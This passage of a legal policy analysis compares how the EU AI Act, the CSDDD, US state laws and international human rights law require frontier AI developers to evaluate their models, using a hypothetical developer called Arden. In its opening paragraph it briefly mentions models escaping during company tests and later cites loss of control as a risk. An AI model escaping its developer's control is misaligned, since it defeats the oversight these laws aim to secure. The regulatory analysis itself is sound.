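The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a possible gap in the EU's rules. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. According to Constantin, some lawyers therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over what happens during a company's tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape. The Commission maintains that the Act applies in full. Its argument is good if the model was already on the market, and Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development. The lawyers' case is much stronger for a model that nobody outside the company has been able to use. The CSDDD does not exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

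People harmed by a model get little from any of these statutes. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and a person harmed by a developer's broken promise cannot sue under the main safety duties. In the EU, anyone may complain to the AI Office about matters under its sole authority (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), and the office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model. The Act does not entitle complainants to compensation, or to the reasoned decision that the CSDDD requires.

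The Commission dropped its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. New EU product liability rules that cover software will apply from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. The woman whose diagnosis became public could claim under them only if the disclosure had harmed her physical health or caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

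Affected people also have a small part in choosing the tests under the Code. Signatories gather public opinion and consult experts, but the Code has no equivalent of the CSDDD's duty to consult the people whose rights a company could harm. This matters little for pathogen tests, which virologists should design, but it matters more for manipulation tests, because the people most exposed may know forms of pressure that no engineer would think of testing.

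All the laws rely heavily on the developer's own methods and word, since the developer usually runs the tests, sets the limit for acceptable risk and writes the report. The open letter on AI safety criticized this reliance in the EU, where the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Some of this reliance is justified because evaluation methods change every few months, and a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. That is a reason to let developers propose the tests, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders can repeat them.

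| Question | EU AI Act, with the Code | US state laws | South Korea | Council of Europe convention | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large developers, but only as their own policies promise | Companies with systems above 10²⁶ operations must assess risks | Whoever national law names | No express duty to test; covers companies with very large turnover, whatever their models can do |
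| For which harms? | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights | In California, catastrophes with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Risks to safety, in general terms | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Listed human rights, wherever the victims live, but probably not users' crimes |
| When? | Before release, at set points in development and after major changes | When the policy promises; California requires a published summary at release | Throughout the system's life | Before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate | Before release by implication, then after significant changes and at least every five years |
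| To what standard? | State of the art, with detailed rules on skill, time and access | The developer's own | None in the act | Left to states; HUDERIA is optional | Appropriate measures that yield accurate and reliable information |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, which can test the model, and outside evaluators | State authorities; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The science ministry | Whatever body each state chooses | National supervisors, with no express power to test |
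| What follows a failure? | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | An order, then a fine of up to about $20,000 | Remedies under national law | Orders and fines, with a cap of 3% of turnover; compensation only if national law provides it |

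## Should evaluation duties sit in due diligence law, AI law or both?

From July 2029, Arden would have to comply with two EU laws for the same model. It would evaluate the model under the AI Act and report to the AI Office in Brussels. It would also carry out due diligence under the CSDDD and answer to the Irish supervisor. Lawyers, campaigners and UN officials disagree about which kind of law should contain the duty to test, though many want some combination of the two.

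### When both EU laws apply

Under Article 1(3) of the CSDDD, if the directive conflicts with another EU law that pursues the same objectives and imposes more extensive or more specific obligations, the other law prevails to the extent of the conflict. The AI Act's duty to evaluate is more specific than the CSDDD's duty to assess, so Arden's lawyers might argue that a developer that complies with the AI Act has no further obligations.

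In its short analysis *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) expects companies to argue that complying with the AI Act satisfies their due diligence duties. Its example is an AI system for hiring, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, so the company that sells it must manage risks to fundamental rights. If the system harms workers anyway, it is unclear whether compliance with the Act is enough or whether the company also owed them broader due diligence. BIICL calls on the European Commission to clarify this.

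The wording of Article 1(3) favours the broader duty, because overlapping duties do not necessarily conflict. Arden can run the pathogen tests that the AI Act requires and also ask patient groups about leaks of medical data. The duties would conflict if, for example, an AI rule forbade Arden to reveal details of its pathogen tests and the CSDDD required it to share them with the people it consulted. The AI rule would then prevail on that point, and the rest of the CSDDD would still apply.

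Worker consultation is a clearer case. BIICL argues that large providers of high-risk systems should consult workers and their representatives under the CSDDD because AI may affect millions of people's jobs. The AI Act does not require this, but it leaves existing EU law on employment and fundamental rights in place, and BIICL concludes that the CSDDD should arguably prevail. The CSDDD hardly needs to prevail, though, because a company can consult its workers without breaching the AI Act.

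BIICL also asked how far down the supply chain an AI company would have to look, because the Commission had proposed limiting due diligence mostly to direct business partners. The final 2026 text does not include that limit.

Very large online platforms face a third law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess each year how their services could harm fundamental rights. If Meta builds its model into a Facebook chatbot, it might have to assess that chatbot under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the CSDDD.

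*Compliance through Assessing Fundamental Rights*, published on the Italian legal website Filodiritto, warns that companies could also be fined twice. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million under each law. The EU principle of *ne bis in idem* protects people and companies from being punished twice for the same offence, but the EU's Court of Justice has accepted parallel penalties where the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate and the total is proportionate. The offences may also differ, since Arden could run excellent pathogen tests and still ignore its data labellers. Coordination between the AI Office and the Irish supervisor would probably solve this problem.

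### The case for general due diligence law

Supporters of general due diligence law start from the people a company may harm. In IHRB's *Regulating AI is messy* (2024), Lucy Purdon builds on the B-Tech project's view that due diligence is the basis for managing AI risk. Purdon adds that companies should do it before releasing a product, and that AI laws leave it unclear how people harmed by AI can get redress.

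The breadth of due diligence law matters because developing a model can cause harm long before anyone uses it. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that due diligence laws could improve monitoring of AI's effects on workers and the environment around the world. An AI Act evaluation of Arden's model would not cover the wages of Arden's data labellers in Nairobi or the water its data centres use.

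The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objects that the AI Act lets companies export systems that are banned inside the EU. It also objects that the Act sets no clear red lines even after an organisation has assessed a system's effects on fundamental rights. The group wants legislators to "shift from regulating machines to protecting people". The CSDDD does better on exports because it covers harm wherever it occurs, at least where the harm arises from a company's own operations.

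Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag describe the AI Act as a law that uses the language of rights to manage risk, according to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The provider of a high-risk system identifies risks, applies controls and accepts the remaining risk. Mei and Sag don't mean to dismiss the Act, but their description gives supporters of due diligence law a reason not to leave people's rights to the AI Office, since a risk that is acceptable on average can still fall on one person.

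These are good reasons to keep due diligence law, but weaker reasons to rely on it to mandate evaluations. Even *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* concedes that legislators wrote the French and German laws for multinationals in general, and that the laws may need adapting to the technology sector. Adapting due diligence law to frontier models would mean adding what the CSDDD lacks, including a trigger based on what a model can do, a list of dangers to test for and standards for the tests, and the result would be close to an AI statute.

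### Due diligence inside AI legislation

The UN human rights office wants states to regulate AI developers and require due diligence from them. According to CADE, the office's June 2026 report says that states cannot treat risk assessment as a one-off exercise. The assessments should also capture harms that build up gradually or fall on whole groups, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The office advises states not to use a system, or to prohibit its use, if a serious risk cannot be adequately reduced. This advice concerns particular high-risk uses, so it is not a proposed release threshold for general-purpose models.

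Campaigners had suggested something similar five years earlier. *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), proposed mandatory risk assessment and due diligence before deployment for every AI system not under a ban or moratorium, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Systems with severe impacts would face a moratorium, followed by a second assessment that might lead to a permanent ban. ECNL insisted that a ban had to be a real possibility, since otherwise the moratorium would only be a delay.

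The advantage of this approach is that one law could combine a definite duty to test with consultation, complaints and remedy. For example, a revised AI Act could require Arden to evaluate its model for leaks of personal data, ask patient groups which leaks would do the most harm, and compensate anyone whose diagnosis the model revealed. No current law imposes all three duties.

The UN human rights office's guide for legislators, *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, advises them to define the problem, look for gaps in existing law, check whether that law works in practice, choose a mix of binding and voluntary measures, and then design oversight. Under that approach, the EU would have little reason to write a second pathogen-testing duty into the CSDDD, because the AI Act already has one that a specialist office can enforce. The larger gaps concern compensation, consultation and harms too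 small to count as systemic.

Due diligence could remain paperwork even if AI law required it. At a B-Tech panel in Geneva in July 2026, speakers said that most AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere and take little account of local laws, data or labour markets. As a result, due diligence becomes a compliance exercise that companies finish before the product arrives, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026). A rule that required evaluation only before release could have the same effect, because a developer might test its model thoroughly in English without checking the advice it gives in Hausa.

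### Separate AI statutes

Legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have put their rules for frontier developers in AI statutes. There is a strong practical argument for this. A requirement to give outside evaluators 20 working days with a version of the model without safeguards makes sense for an AI developer but not for a supermarket. A CSDDD supervisor oversees companies ranging from banks to food companies, whereas the AI Office supervises a small number of model developers and can employ people who understand their tests.

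Separate AI statutes can also use technical standards. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has referenced in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Engineers can update such a standard much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Human rights law has no comparable way to define a good test.

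The EU may not keep its AI rules in a single statute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers, countries butt heads on AI Act's sectoral interplay*, reported in April that centre-right members of the European Parliament wanted to move AI rules into sector-specific laws. Some governments warned that this could weaken protection and fragment compliance. According to DLA Piper, the amendments the EU adopted in July clarify when the AI Act covers AI built into regulated products. The duty to evaluate the most capable models stayed in the Act.

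Several writers see no need to choose between due diligence law and AI law. Fasciglione (2026), in *Governing AI Risks Across Regulatory Layers*, calls the CSDDD's due diligence and the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments "functionally complementary". Due diligence covers the whole company, while the AI Act's assessment covers one high-risk system in use. Fasciglione's case study is credit scoring, where a risk to people's rights can come from the design of the system or from the way a bank uses it. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise favours combining companies' own measures with binding law.

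The EU already combines general and specific due diligence laws in other areas. *How do the pieces fit in the puzzle?* (Holly, Lysgaard and colleagues, 2022) explains that special rules for batteries and for minerals from conflict areas apply alongside the general directive, the CSDDD. The batteries law is more specific in some respects, but it covers only certain companies and only their supply chains. *Together with the CS3D, other special regulations establish due diligence obligations*, an article by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, still describes the CSDDD as the general standard after the 2026 cuts.

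Due diligence law now covers fewer frontier AI developers than AI law does. An evaluation duty that existed only in the CSDDD would miss Mistral and any new laboratory without customers. The testing duty therefore belongs in AI law, and due diligence law should cover what the tests leave out.

### Does international law require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it may threaten human survival. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They accept that nobody knows the probability, and build their argument around that uncertainty.

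Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is a general principle of international law that extends to AI.

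Lawyers dispute whether precaution is a general or customary principle of international law. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. International judges have been more favourable to it since then, but mainly in environmental cases.

It is also unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only allows them to. Druzin and colleagues prefer the stronger reading, relying on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about seabed mining. The tribunal held that a state's own duty of due diligence applies where evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications of risk, and that a state breaches the duty if it disregards those indications.

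Critics reply that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulation would do more harm than good. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, who is known for opposing broad precautionary rules but accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Human rights treaties forbid states to take life arbitrarily, but they do not bind private companies, because they developed to protect citizens from governments. The UN Guiding Principles do not change that. Druzin and colleagues think international law may one day bind companies directly, but accept that it does not yet. Arden therefore could not breach the right to life under a treaty, however recklessly it released a model.

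A state can breach the right to life by failing to protect people from others. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters and to dangerous activities such as a waste site or a reservoir near homes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, extends the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on their own territory. A government could therefore not excuse itself on the grounds that a model's victims lived in another country.

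This duty requires a state to keep assessing the risks and to put in place laws and authorities that deter threats to life. Its rules for dangerous activities must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must require everyone involved to take practical precautions. In *Tătar v. Romania*, which Druzin and colleagues cite, the European Court found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks and inform the public. A state that let developers release frontier models without any evaluation could face a similar complaint.

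Druzin and colleagues go further and suggest reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to fully understand their products' dangers before a state allowed those products onto the market. They acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Developers also could not meet this requirement, because no test can prove that a model has no dangerous ability. A duty to test to a stated standard would be more workable.

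They also argue that a developer that goes ahead without being able to predict the effects should bear more responsibility. If courts accepted this, developers would have less reason to avoid testing.

The argument is weakest where it moves from known dangers to unknown ones. People knew that the waste site and the reservoir existed and roughly how they could kill. The Human Rights Committee considered future sea-level rise in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which Druzin and colleagues cite, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had 10 to 15 years to act. A government could likewise say that it still has time to act on AI. The argument is stronger for engineered pathogens than for human extinction, because people already know that epidemics kill and an uplift study can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen.

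Human rights treaties are also difficult to enforce. The United States, where most leading developers are based, has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not allow individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. A claimant would have better prospects against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, because the European Court of Human Rights can hear the case.

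Even a successful claim would not settle whether evaluation duties belong in due diligence law or AI law, since states may choose how to protect life and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. But the requirements they list are closer to the AI Act than to the CSDDD, because the AI Act provides for specialist supervision and a power to recall models. They criticize the AI Act for not directly addressing human extinction, although the Code of Practice now covers loss of control.

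### What reform would take

Three reforms would bring the CSDDD closer to requiring evaluations or connect it better with the AI Act.

| Reform | Who would have to agree | What would change for Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Add product use to the CSDDD | The Commission, Parliament and governments, or Ireland alone in its own law | It would have to consider misuse by its users, but could still argue about the method |
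| Issue sector guidelines for AI | The Commission | It would have to explain why it had skipped a recommended test |
| Accept AI Act evaluations as evidence of due diligence | The Commission for guidance, EU legislators for a binding rule | It could use one set of tests for both laws, for the risks they cover |

Extending the directive to product use would need a Commission proposal and the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, which cut the directive back in February 2026. Governments kept customers' use of products out of the text in 2022. A general clause on product use would also cover the makers of cars, pesticides and alcohol, who would all lobby against it.

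A clause limited to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk would have fewer opponents in Europe. But it would mostly cover American companies, and the EU would have to reconcile it with its 2025 trade commitments to the United States. The best opportunity at EU level is the Commission's 2031 review, after voters have elected a new Parliament. Ireland could act sooner by widening the definition in its own law, but that would risk a dispute with companies that employ many people in Dublin.

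Even if the reform succeeded, Arden could still try to defend its desk study.

Sector guidelines are politically easier because the Commission can issue them without a vote in Parliament. *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, notes that the OECD's AI guidance includes tables linking each step to about 20 other frameworks, including the AI Act and the CSDDD. The Commission could copy that format and refer developers to the testing rules in the Code of Practice instead of writing its own.

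Guidelines cannot add users' conduct to the chain of activities, but they could use a frontier model to illustrate the Commission's view of harm linked to a company's own operations. The Commission has no deadline for writing sector guidance, so developers' customers, human rights groups and the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

The third reform suits current politics best because it would save companies work. Arden can already submit its AI Act evaluation to the Irish supervisor, but the reform would tell supervisors how much weight to give it. This could work like the presumption attached to harmonised standards. If Arden had evaluated its model for pathogen risks as the Code requires, the supervisor would accept that part of the assessment unless someone produced evidence against it.

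A presumption should cover only the risks that Arden tested, because even an excellent pathogen study is no evidence about leaked diagnoses or the pay of data labellers. Companies may well ask for compliance with the AI Act to count as compliance with the whole CSDDD, but that would remove the consultation, complaints and worldwide coverage that make due diligence law worth having. The Irish supervisor would also need access to the report that Arden sends to the AI Office, including the samples of the model's answers, and both authorities would have to protect its confidential contents.

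The rule could also work against a developer. If the AI Office found that Arden had skipped a required evaluation, the Irish supervisor could treat the finding as proof of inadequate due diligence. Similarly, under EU competition law, national courts hearing damages claims may not contradict a Commission decision that a company broke the rules. A comparable rule for AI would spare victims from having to prove for themselves that the developer had failed to test. But it would need legislation, and companies would resist it as strongly as they resisted the civil liability regime that the EU has just removed.
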